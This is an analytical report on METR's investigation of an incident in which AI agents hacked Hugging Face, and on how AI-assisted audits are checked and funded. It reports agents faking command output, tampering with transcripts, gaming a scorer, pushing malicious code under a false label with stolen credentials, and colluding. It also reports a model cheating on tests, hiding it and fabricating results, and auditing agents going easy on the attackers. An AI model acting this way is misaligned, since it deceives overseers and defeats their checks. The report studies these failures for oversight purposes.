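
The evidence passed through several stages before a person saw it. Sol flagged entries in each sweep, and analysis agents, often with sub-agents under them, wrote up a selection of them. The three investigators worked from these write-ups and looked up a few passages in the transcripts.

If the average transcript was 5 million tokens long, as in the worked example above, the whole set came to about 4.9 billion words. The agents cut this to a thousand pages, or half a million words at 500 words a page, before the investigators started reading. That is about one word in 10,000, and it would still take one person 33 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

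No analysis agent saw the whole set either. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, noted in an X thread that a single agent can fit only a tiny fraction of the data into its context window. The data in the worked example would fill 26,000 windows of 250,000 tokens each. An agent at the top of a tree therefore relied on its sub-agents' summaries, much as the investigators relied on the summaries it wrote for them.

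The investigators read some of the raw material, including many messages and parts of many transcripts. Analysis agents picked out most of these parts, OpenAI's researchers suggested a few, and METR chose some others at random. Only the random selections gave METR a fair chance of noticing what both the agents and OpenAI had overlooked.

One of the report's charts, which sorts the agents' messages by project, relied on a chain of three AI steps. The investigators wrote rough notes on the projects they knew about, and an analysis agent turned the notes into 56 categories. Another agent built a program that used a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to assign each message to a category. METR did this at the last minute and never checked what context Terra received with each message. The investigators noticed that Terra often confused two categories, tampering with transcripts and tricking the scorer.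 Merging them was sensible, but it did not fix any errors the investigators had missed.

### Mistakes METR found

While making an early draft of a figure, an analysis agent left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another agent reported several made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also asked an agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims proved unfounded on inspection, though it did find good examples of agents in conflict with each other.

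Some results depended on how Sol interpreted the question. METR's final sweep found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier sweeps with looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%. The sweep for agents that considered warning a human produced ten hits, but only three to six were real. A person can easily check ten hits, but not the thousands that a sweep for a common behavior might produce.

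Sol found faked commands in 96 transcripts but missed those of the agent that had founded the message board, which METR describes in detail. METR expects the true number of such transcripts to be somewhat higher than 96, but nobody knows how much higher, so the share Sol missed can't be calculated.

In the clearest example of bias, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and labeled the code a temporary network diagnostic. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked by METR to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the message board.

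METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators worry that this made their report too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception, and that it exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The bias could therefore have made the incident look better or worse than it was.

METR got somewhat better results by changing the analysis agents' instructions. It still believes that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

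The investigators also ran short of time to read the AI analysis. They left the analysis from the three sweeps mostly unread, and they only skimmed another sweep, which looked for other organizations that the agents had hacked on their way to Hugging Face. That sweep seemed to show no other major target except OpenAI. This finding is important but rests on a quick reading, and more computing would not have made it more reliable.

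Sloan also argues that, even if the model made no mistakes, people who had it read documents for them would get answers to their questions but miss the new ones they would have thought of while reading. The discovery of the faked commands partly supports this. The investigators came across them while following up on a deception sweep, and only then wrote a sweep for tampering. But analysis agents did much of the follow-up, so new questions can also arise when people delegate the reading.

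### What the checks measured

METR's best-known check was the tracing of 100 random messages to their authors. Besides the 93 for which an analysis agent found the exact action, METR believes that it identified the right author for six more and failed completely on one. (The rows of METR's table add up to 101, perhaps because it counts one message twice.)

Several of the failures came from gaps in the records rather than mistakes by the analysis agent. Three messages were posted after the relevant transcript ended, and two came from periods erased when the agent's working environment restarted. METR concluded that its transcripts came from the agents responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the message board. The sample alone does not quite support that conclusion, because if 99 of 100 random messages have a match, the true share could still be as low as about 95%.

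The earlier round of this check, on the second visit, went worse. The analysis agent traced only three of the 15 messages about the attack to their writers, but OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more carefully and traced six. The agent had therefore missed half of the traceable messages, in a task with a definite answer. For the final round, METR told the agent to search exhaustively and to try new methods whenever it failed.

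The reconstructed times were also mostly accurate. To test them, METR hid times it knew, estimated each one from the times around it, and compared the estimates with the known times. The median error was about 12 seconds, nine in ten estimates were within about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The test was somewhat easy, because known times tend to cluster and METR tested only those with another known time on each side. OpenAI then supplied the true times of 20 actions, ten of which METR had estimated, and those estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

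METR's software reassembled the fragments on the message board and decoded 4,489 files. People hardly need to check the result, because a wrongly assembled file will usually fail to open.

In all of these cases, outside evidence could show that the model was wrong. There is no comparable check on its claims about why an agent joined the attack or whether it meant to deceive anyone. METR's success with messages, times and files is good evidence for its chronology of the attack, but much weaker evidence for its account of the agents' motives.

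### Other evidence on AI judgment

METR had reported similar problems in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which its August report cites. METR had found that agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts, and that they often broke rules and acted deceptively on hard tasks.

OpenAI introduced Sol about a month after that report, and METR had similar complaints about it in August. An investigator has to decide what matters, and the analysis agents' reports often failed to highlight the most important findings. Auditors may therefore need more than a newer model to solve the problem.

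### Whether the model could have lied

A patient investigator can find signs of bias and carelessness, but deliberate deception would be harder to detect. METR had reason to consider this possibility, since other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack and the model already had a record of cheating.

In June, METR (2026) tested Sol on software tasks and estimated how long a task it could handle, measured in the time a skilled person would need. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, Sol had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model. It exploited bugs, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide what it had done. R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledges cases of "fabricating research results" in the model's documentation,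 which is especially worrying if the model is to be used as a research assistant.

However, cheating on a test differs from lying for someone else, because Sol could raise its own score by cheating, while an analysis agent had no obvious score to gain by protecting the attackers. Agents on the message board often helped each other to their own detriment, which is more relevant evidence. An analysis agent read the same appeals for help that had persuaded those agents, so it could in principle have responded the same way.

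METR could not rule this out because copies of the same model did most of the checking. Sol searched for agents that deceived humans, and another copy summarized the results, reporting only rare and weak cases. A person could confirm that the quoted passages were real but could not see what the model had left out. Sloan imagines a model that reads everything related models wrote and reports no problems.

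Sol reported the faked commands, the attempts to evade security checks and the agents' own remarks that the attack was out of scope. A model trying to protect the attackers would probably have left out at least some of this. OpenAI's researchers also told METR that their separate, ongoing search for severe deception had found nothing notable. Greenblatt wrote that the team had no strong reason to expect the analysis agents to sabotage the investigation.

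Large-scale deception by Sol therefore seems unlikely, but a few omissions are possible. Greenblatt is more concerned about future incidents. The agents in this one reasoned in ordinary language and were not generally much more capable than people, and Greenblatt expects both to change. Greenblatt also thinks that incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than better AI is making them easier to investigate. This is one experienced investigator's judgment rather than a measurement, but the incident was not easy to understand even with analysis agents about as capable as the agents they studied.

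### What people could have read

TNW quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh objecting to both the flawed tools and how little time people had. Greenblatt conceded much of the first point by joking about a "slop-vestigation". METR answers that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

The arithmetic supports METR. The 160-odd years of full-time reading in the worked example, at 250 words a minute, come to 325,000 hours. At $150 an hour, that would cost about $49 million, or 1,500 times as much as one pass by Sol. OpenAI would have had to admit about 2,000 full-time readers for them to finish in the four weeks between METR's agreement and its report, or about 800 if the transcripts averaged only 2 million tokens.

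At 250 words a minute, three people reading for ten hours a day on all six days would have covered 3.6 million tokens, less than one average transcript. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes ordinary prose, and the agents wrote in abbreviations and fragments that METR found hard to follow without a lot of context.

The investigators could have read the message board's text themselves and delegated the rest. The board contained about 63,000 messages that were not files. Judging by the examples METR published, a typical message might be 30 words long, which would make about 1.9 million words in total. At 100 words a minute, to allow for the abbreviations, three people could have read them all in about two and a half weeks.

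METR's team might have learned about the faked commands sooner by reading the board in order. On July 9, an agent announced there that it could fake the output of a command, and another immediately asked whether the technique could "FAKE_FLAG_TOOL_OUTPUT". METR had the full board from the end of its first visit, on July 31, but according to Greenblatt, the team learned about the faked commands only on its third visit, in mid-August. Without the transcripts, though, someone reading the exchange might not have understood it or known whether the technique worked.

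In a slower investigation, people could have read the board first and then used text searches to choose which transcripts to read closely. This would have covered far fewer transcripts and produced poor estimates of how common each behavior was, but it might have given a more reliable account of the main events.

### What better checks would cost

METR could have added checks for much less than it spent on the original analysis. The table uses the same assumptions as the worked example: 1,300 transcripts of 5 million tokens each, $5 per million input tokens, and $150 an hour for people's time.

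| Check | Cost |
|---|---:|
| Ask Sol one question about every transcript again | $32,500 |
| Ask another company's model one question about every transcript | $32,500 |
| Ask another company's model all twelve questions about a tenth of the transcripts | $39,000 |
| Have people check 300 reported findings, at 10 minutes each | $7,500 |
| Have people read 300 random passages of 2,000 words | $6,000 |

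Asking the same model again can be cheaper than the table suggests. OpenAI promises to keep cached text for at least 30 minutes, according to its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. If the auditor repeats the question within that time, the second reading costs about $3,250.

Repeating an analysis works well against random mistakes. If Sol overlooks 30% of cases on each pass, and does so independently each time, two passes together miss 9%. But METR thinks Sol missed faked commands mainly because they ran in background processes that were hard to follow, so a second pass would probably miss many of the same ones. Repetition also doesn't correct a shared bias. In the malicious code case, the second analysis agent was more lenient than the first.

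Another company's model would be more likely to make different mistakes and would have less in common with the attackers. Investigators could then focus on the passages where the two models disagree. The second model would not necessarily be neutral, since METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorized message boards. OpenAI would also have to let it read the transcripts, and access to a tenth of them might be easier to negotiate than access to all of them.

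Human review of a random sample is the cheapest of these checks, but it only estimates the share of findings that are wrong. If people check 300 random findings and all are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the findings are wrong. This would be a big improvement on spot-checking passages that an analysis agent chose.

Finding what the model missed is much harder. The worked example contains about 2.4 million passages of 2,000 words. If people read 300 at random and find nothing the model overlooked, up to 1% of all the passages, or about 24,000, could still contain something it missed. An auditor can use a sample like this to show that the model isn't missing a common behavior, but not to rule out that it missed a single decisive message.

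To test how well the model detects rare misconduct, an auditor could plant examples in copies of 100 context windows and check how many the model reports. Running all twelve sweeps over them would cost about $1,500, but people would have to spend days writing convincing examples. The test would measure carelessness better than dishonesty, because a model that recognized the planted cases could report them and still omit real ones.

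Running a second model on a tenth of the transcripts and having people read both human samples would cost $52,500, or about 13% of METR's computing bill. Reading the samples would take 90 hours, which is half of the six days that three investigators had in OpenAI's offices, the only place they could read the transcripts.

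## Who could pay for audits, and with what powers

METR could have paid for a second model to check the first, but it could not have bought more days in OpenAI's offices. Whoever funds an audit may also choose the auditor, own the computers or be able to stop the work, and these powers can matter more than the money. The table compares six sources of funding, assuming that no law gives the auditor a right of access.

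| Source of money | Who chooses the auditor | Who can end the work | Who supplies the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free credits from the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Fee from the developer | Developer | Developer, within the contract | Auditor or developer |
| Levy on all developers | Public body | Public body or developer | Auditor, paid from the levy |
| Public budget | Government | Government or developer | Government |
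| Donations | Auditor, if the developer agrees | Donor or developer | Auditor |
| Insurance | Insurer | Insurer or developer | Auditor, paid by the insurer |

The developer appears in every row because it can refuse to hand over its records in each case, and only a legal power to demand them would change that.

### Credits and fees from the developer

An auditor that relies on free API credits can reduce its dependence on any one company by accepting them from several. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. It accepts API credits from six companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If OpenAI withdrew its credits, AVERI could still run models from Google or Anthropic, though it would need OpenAI's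 consent to see OpenAI's records.

Who owns the computers also matters less if the owner can't see what the auditor does on them. In August, AVERI tested one of Google's Gemini models inside a sealed part of Google's cloud, which kept Google from reading the test questions and AVERI from copying the model. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. A similar arrangement might let another company's model read OpenAI's transcripts without exposing them. But AVERI's test used a small model on a single chip, and Google still ran part of the system that verified the setup.

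An auditor can spend a fee with any supplier, but the client normally picks the auditor. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. When Anthropic announced this arrangement, it said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture also has an interest in Anthropic's goodwill beyond this fee, because in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to bring Claude to business customers and train about 30,000 Accenture employees.

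Evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Accenture is so large that one evaluation fee hardly makes it dependent. The partnership is a greater concern because it is probably worth much more than the fee.

A developer can also give up control without changing who pays. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of part of its August risk report or redact any of the review, though it made no redactions. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk team.

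The new terms include no veto. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, quotes Anthropic as saying that it can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are much better than those METR had at OpenAI in August, but Anthropic offered them and could presumably decline to renew them.

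If fees are voluntary, developers may also not want to buy the most useful audits. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, has proposed that outsiders examine how models change during training. MINT Research reports that Apollo doubts it could sell this to developers as help with fixing bugs. Developers already investigate failures that interfere with their products, and they have the least reason to examine the cases that most need an outsider.

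### What happens when the audited party pays

Brundage cites financial auditing as a warning against funding audits with the audited company's money. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. Enron collapsed the following year. One scandal can't show how often payment distorts an auditor's judgment, though, since most companies pay their auditors and don't collapse.

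Bond ratings provide better evidence, because one rating agency changed who paid it. Until 1974, investors paid Standard & Poor's for its ratings of corporate bonds, while Moody's already charged the companies issuing the bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose to about the level of Moody's.

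The closest thing to a direct test of an alternative comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator on 473 plants. They randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

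- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

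This is strong evidence that the rules for hiring and paying auditors affect what they report. But the four changes were made together, so the experiment can't show how much the pooled payment would have achieved without the repeated measurements. The bond study suggests that payment matters even when nothing else changes.

Two features of the Gujarat system, repeat measurements and random assignment of auditors, would be hard to copy for AI. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again, but nobody can measure whether an AI agent meant to deceive. A regulator could have a second team analyze a random tenth of the transcripts, but if the teams disagreed about the agent's motives, the regulator would not know which was right. Random assignment also requires many interchangeable auditors. With a dozen or so specialized evaluators, many of them already working with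 the same few developers, a random draw would often pick one with a conflict of interest or the wrong skills.

### A levy on developers

Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding and a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select." A public body would collect money from every developer and choose and pay the auditor for each job, so the auditor would have no reason to please the developer in the hope of more work.

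American banks already pay for their supervision through compulsory charges. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks, but the comparison omits how those examiners are funded. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, employs its own examiners and covers their costs mainly with charges that banks must pay. After Enron, Congress also created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Public companies fund the board through a compulsory fee based on their market value, and its 2025 budget was about $400 million.

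An AI fund could be much smaller. If five developers each paid $2 million a year, it would have $10 million a year. METR's investigation may have cost $500,000 to $700,000 on the investigators' side, so the fund could pay for 14 to 20 investigations of that size annually. It could also buy computing from a company other than the one under investigation, and keep a reserve so that small auditors wouldn't have to pay in advance.

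A levy works badly if companies can choose who collects it. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched its federal supervisor from the Comptroller to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that agency in 2010. AI developers could similarly seek out lenient states, although a state can write its law to cover any company that sells there.

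California would need new legislation to fund audits through a levy, because AB 1405's registration fee can cover only the cost of running the program. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, requires annual audits from January 1, 2028, but leaves developers to hire the auditors. Developers must also publish a summary of each audit.

Six U.S. House members from both parties proposed a bill in July that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for security audits. The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors, according to Reuters (2026). Accreditation can keep out incompetent firms, but if developers could choose among accredited firms, they could still pick the most lenient. The bill would therefore need a separate rule on how auditors are selected to do what Brundage suggests.

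### Donors and insurers

Donors can fund work that no developer would buy, and they have already paid for computing on the scale of METR's investigation. In July, the foundation Coefficient Giving gave the research group Epoch AI $600,000 for a "compute budget," according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. In October, it gave Epoch AI another $22.7 million for general support. METR says its $71 million in new commitments will fund projects that include incident investigations.

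But donors have interests of their own. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds much of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking, invested in Anthropic in 2021. Even if such a donor never interferes, an evaluator may be wary of upsetting the source of most of its income. Donations are also hard to rely on for audits required by law, because a foundation can change its priorities at any time.

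Insurers have a more direct reason to want an accurate audit, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. An AI insurer could send auditors in the same way, and charge a developer more or refuse to cover it if it turned them away.

Nobody knows yet whether this would work for the largest AI developers. In late 2025, several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies, which suggests they did not think they could price the risk. An insurer also cares only about losses it might have to pay. The attack on Hugging Face was alarming mostly because of what it implied about future agents, which an insurer covering one company's damage would have little reason to investigate. Insurers usually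 keep their inspection reports private.

### What METR's proposal would require

METR's July proposal for investigations after incidents gives an idea of what a fuller inquiry would cost. According to The Decoder, METR wanted independent researchers to lead such investigations or at least review them in depth. They would have four kinds of access:

- They could run every model involved and try to reproduce its behavior in similar situations.
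- They would get complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident.
- They could interview the developer's staff.
- They could have a model search the training data for similar behavior.

At OpenAI, METR got only transcripts and interviews.

METR said a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested publishing narrower findings first so that the public would have the basic facts sooner. The August investigation fits that description, but the full investigation has not followed.

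Searching the training data could cost far more than reading the transcripts did. If the relevant records came to a trillion tokens, reading them once would cost $100,000 with GPT-6 Luna and $2 million with GPT-6 Sol at list prices. METR also thinks it would help to run ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain a model and check whether the bad behavior disappears. For a large model, this could cost millions of dollars. A levy or a government could pay for the test, but the developer would have to run it because only the developer would have the data, software and chips.

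The total also depends on the number of incidents. METR's Frontier Risk Report from May documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Investigating all of them on the scale of the Hugging Face investigation would have cost $17.6 million in computing. Most of these cases probably involved far fewer transcripts, and METR wants deep investigations of only the most serious ones. Someone would have to decide which cases qualify, and in a voluntary system the developer makes that decision too.

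### The air-accident model

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI would give the decision to a federal agency. In the Guardian article that Common Dreams quotes, they propose a body modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It would open an investigation only after "clear triggers," limit it to the incident and bring in outside experts such as METR. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take priority to spare companies several investigations at once.

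Congress gives the NTSB roughly $140 million a year, and the agency has about 400 employees. METR's $400,000 in credits would be 0.3% of that budget. An AI unit with 40 employees at $250,000 each, plus computing for ten investigations the size of METR's, would cost $14 million a year, a tenth of the NTSB's budget. Competing with AI companies' salaries might be the hardest part.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can enter an accident site, take and test wreckage, and subpoena documents and testimony. It reads flight recorders in its own laboratory, so an airline can't limit how long investigators spend with the data. A comparable AI agency could take copies of the transcripts and analyze them on its own machines. The NTSB publishes the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or order changes. Federal law bars the use of its reports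 as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes companies somewhat less afraid to cooperate.

The companies involved still do much of the technical work. The NTSB can make an airline, manufacturer or union with useful expertise a "party" to the investigation. The party pays for its own engineers, who help establish the facts under the NTSB's direction. Parties can propose conclusions, but the NTSB's staff and board decide on the cause without them. Lawyers and insurers can't serve as party representatives.

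OpenAI's researchers helped METR in much the same way, but as the host, OpenAI could decide when to stop. Under a party system, OpenAI's engineers would work for the investigation, and the government could remove them from it.

Parties to an investigation can still have conflicts of interest. RAND warned in *Safety in the Skies*, a study the NTSB commissioned in the late 1990s, that parties are often potential defendants in lawsuits over the same crash. The risk would be greater with AI, where the developer may be the only organization that understands the model. An aircraft investigator who distrusts the manufacturer can turn to airlines and pilots who know the same plane, but hardly anyone outside OpenAI had used the unreleased model.

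Public funding also leaves the agency open to political pressure. Congress can cut the budget, and in May 2025 President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown. Still, a developer would find it harder to end an investigation by lobbying Congress than by declining to invite the investigators back.

### The EU's panel of 60 experts

The European Union already has some of these powers. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts who advise the European Commission, the EU's executive, on general-purpose models. According to TNW, the panel began on June 1 with 60 members. At least 80% must come from the EU or closely associated countries, and no country may have more than three.

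If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert" that sets out the facts and its reasons. The Commission may then investigate. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The Act lets the Commission request documents without an alert, although TNW writes that an alert "switches on" its investigative powers.

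The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts, including panel members, to do it. Unlike METR at OpenAI, it can require the developer to give access through an API or other technical means, and even to the source code, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing.

TNW's comparison with California is slightly misleading because the panel's members advise a regulator, while California's IVOs will sell assessments to companies that want them. The panel couldn't audit every large developer, since its members have other jobs and the Act doesn't give them a staff of investigators.

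TNW is right that the arrangement doesn't settle who pays for the computing. The AI Act partly addresses who pays for the experts' time. EU member states can call on panel members for help with enforcement and may have to pay a fee. The EU budget would presumably cover the experts for an evaluation that the Commission orders. But the Act doesn't specify whether a developer that must provide access through its API also has to provide the tokens for free. The tokens for a few thousand test questions would cost very little, but those for an investigation like METR's could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

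The Act might not have covered most of the Hugging Face attack either. It excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, and the unreleased model behind most of the attack may have been one of these. The Commission could more easily have asked about GPT-5.6 Sol.

### California's subpoena and lawsuit

While the Government Operations Agency prepares its rules for IVOs, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has used older laws to investigate OpenAI. In August, his office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of September it served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face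 hack* (2026), summarizing a Politico article, reports that OpenAI had also made binding security commitments when Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025.

Alabama's attorney general had also announced a subpoena to OpenAI on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Senator Blumenthal sent OpenAI a letter asking whether it had restricted METR's and Redwood's access to information, and requested an answer by September 24 (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). Unlike a subpoena, a letter from one senator does not oblige the company to reply.

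California sued OpenAI on November 16. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state said its subpoenas produced "just a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

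If that account is accurate, the state got much less from its subpoenas in seven weeks than METR got by invitation in three visits. OpenAI disputes the account and says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. It also had more reason to be careful with a prosecutor than with METR, because anything it gave a prosecutor could become evidence against it. A legal power to demand records therefore gets results more slowly than one might expect. But the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce data, whereas METR had to accept OpenAI's refusal to assemble more.

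California pays its own lawyers and investigators, so OpenAI can't influence them through fees or credits. The California Department of Justice says in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost" of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments, but for now taxpayers are paying for the lawsuit. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices in question.

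The state is also asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, half the value of METR's credits. Courts can also count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people who saw a misleading statement, which could make the total far larger.

If the state obtained the transcripts that METR used, it could easily afford to have a model read them. But it would have to either use OpenAI's own model to analyze evidence against OpenAI, the defendant, or ask a court to let a competitor's model read OpenAI's secrets.

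OpenAI has used METR's work in its defense. Listing the company's responses to the incident, a spokesperson said it had "commissioned and published a separate independent report." A developer can benefit from an outside investigation even when the findings are unflattering.
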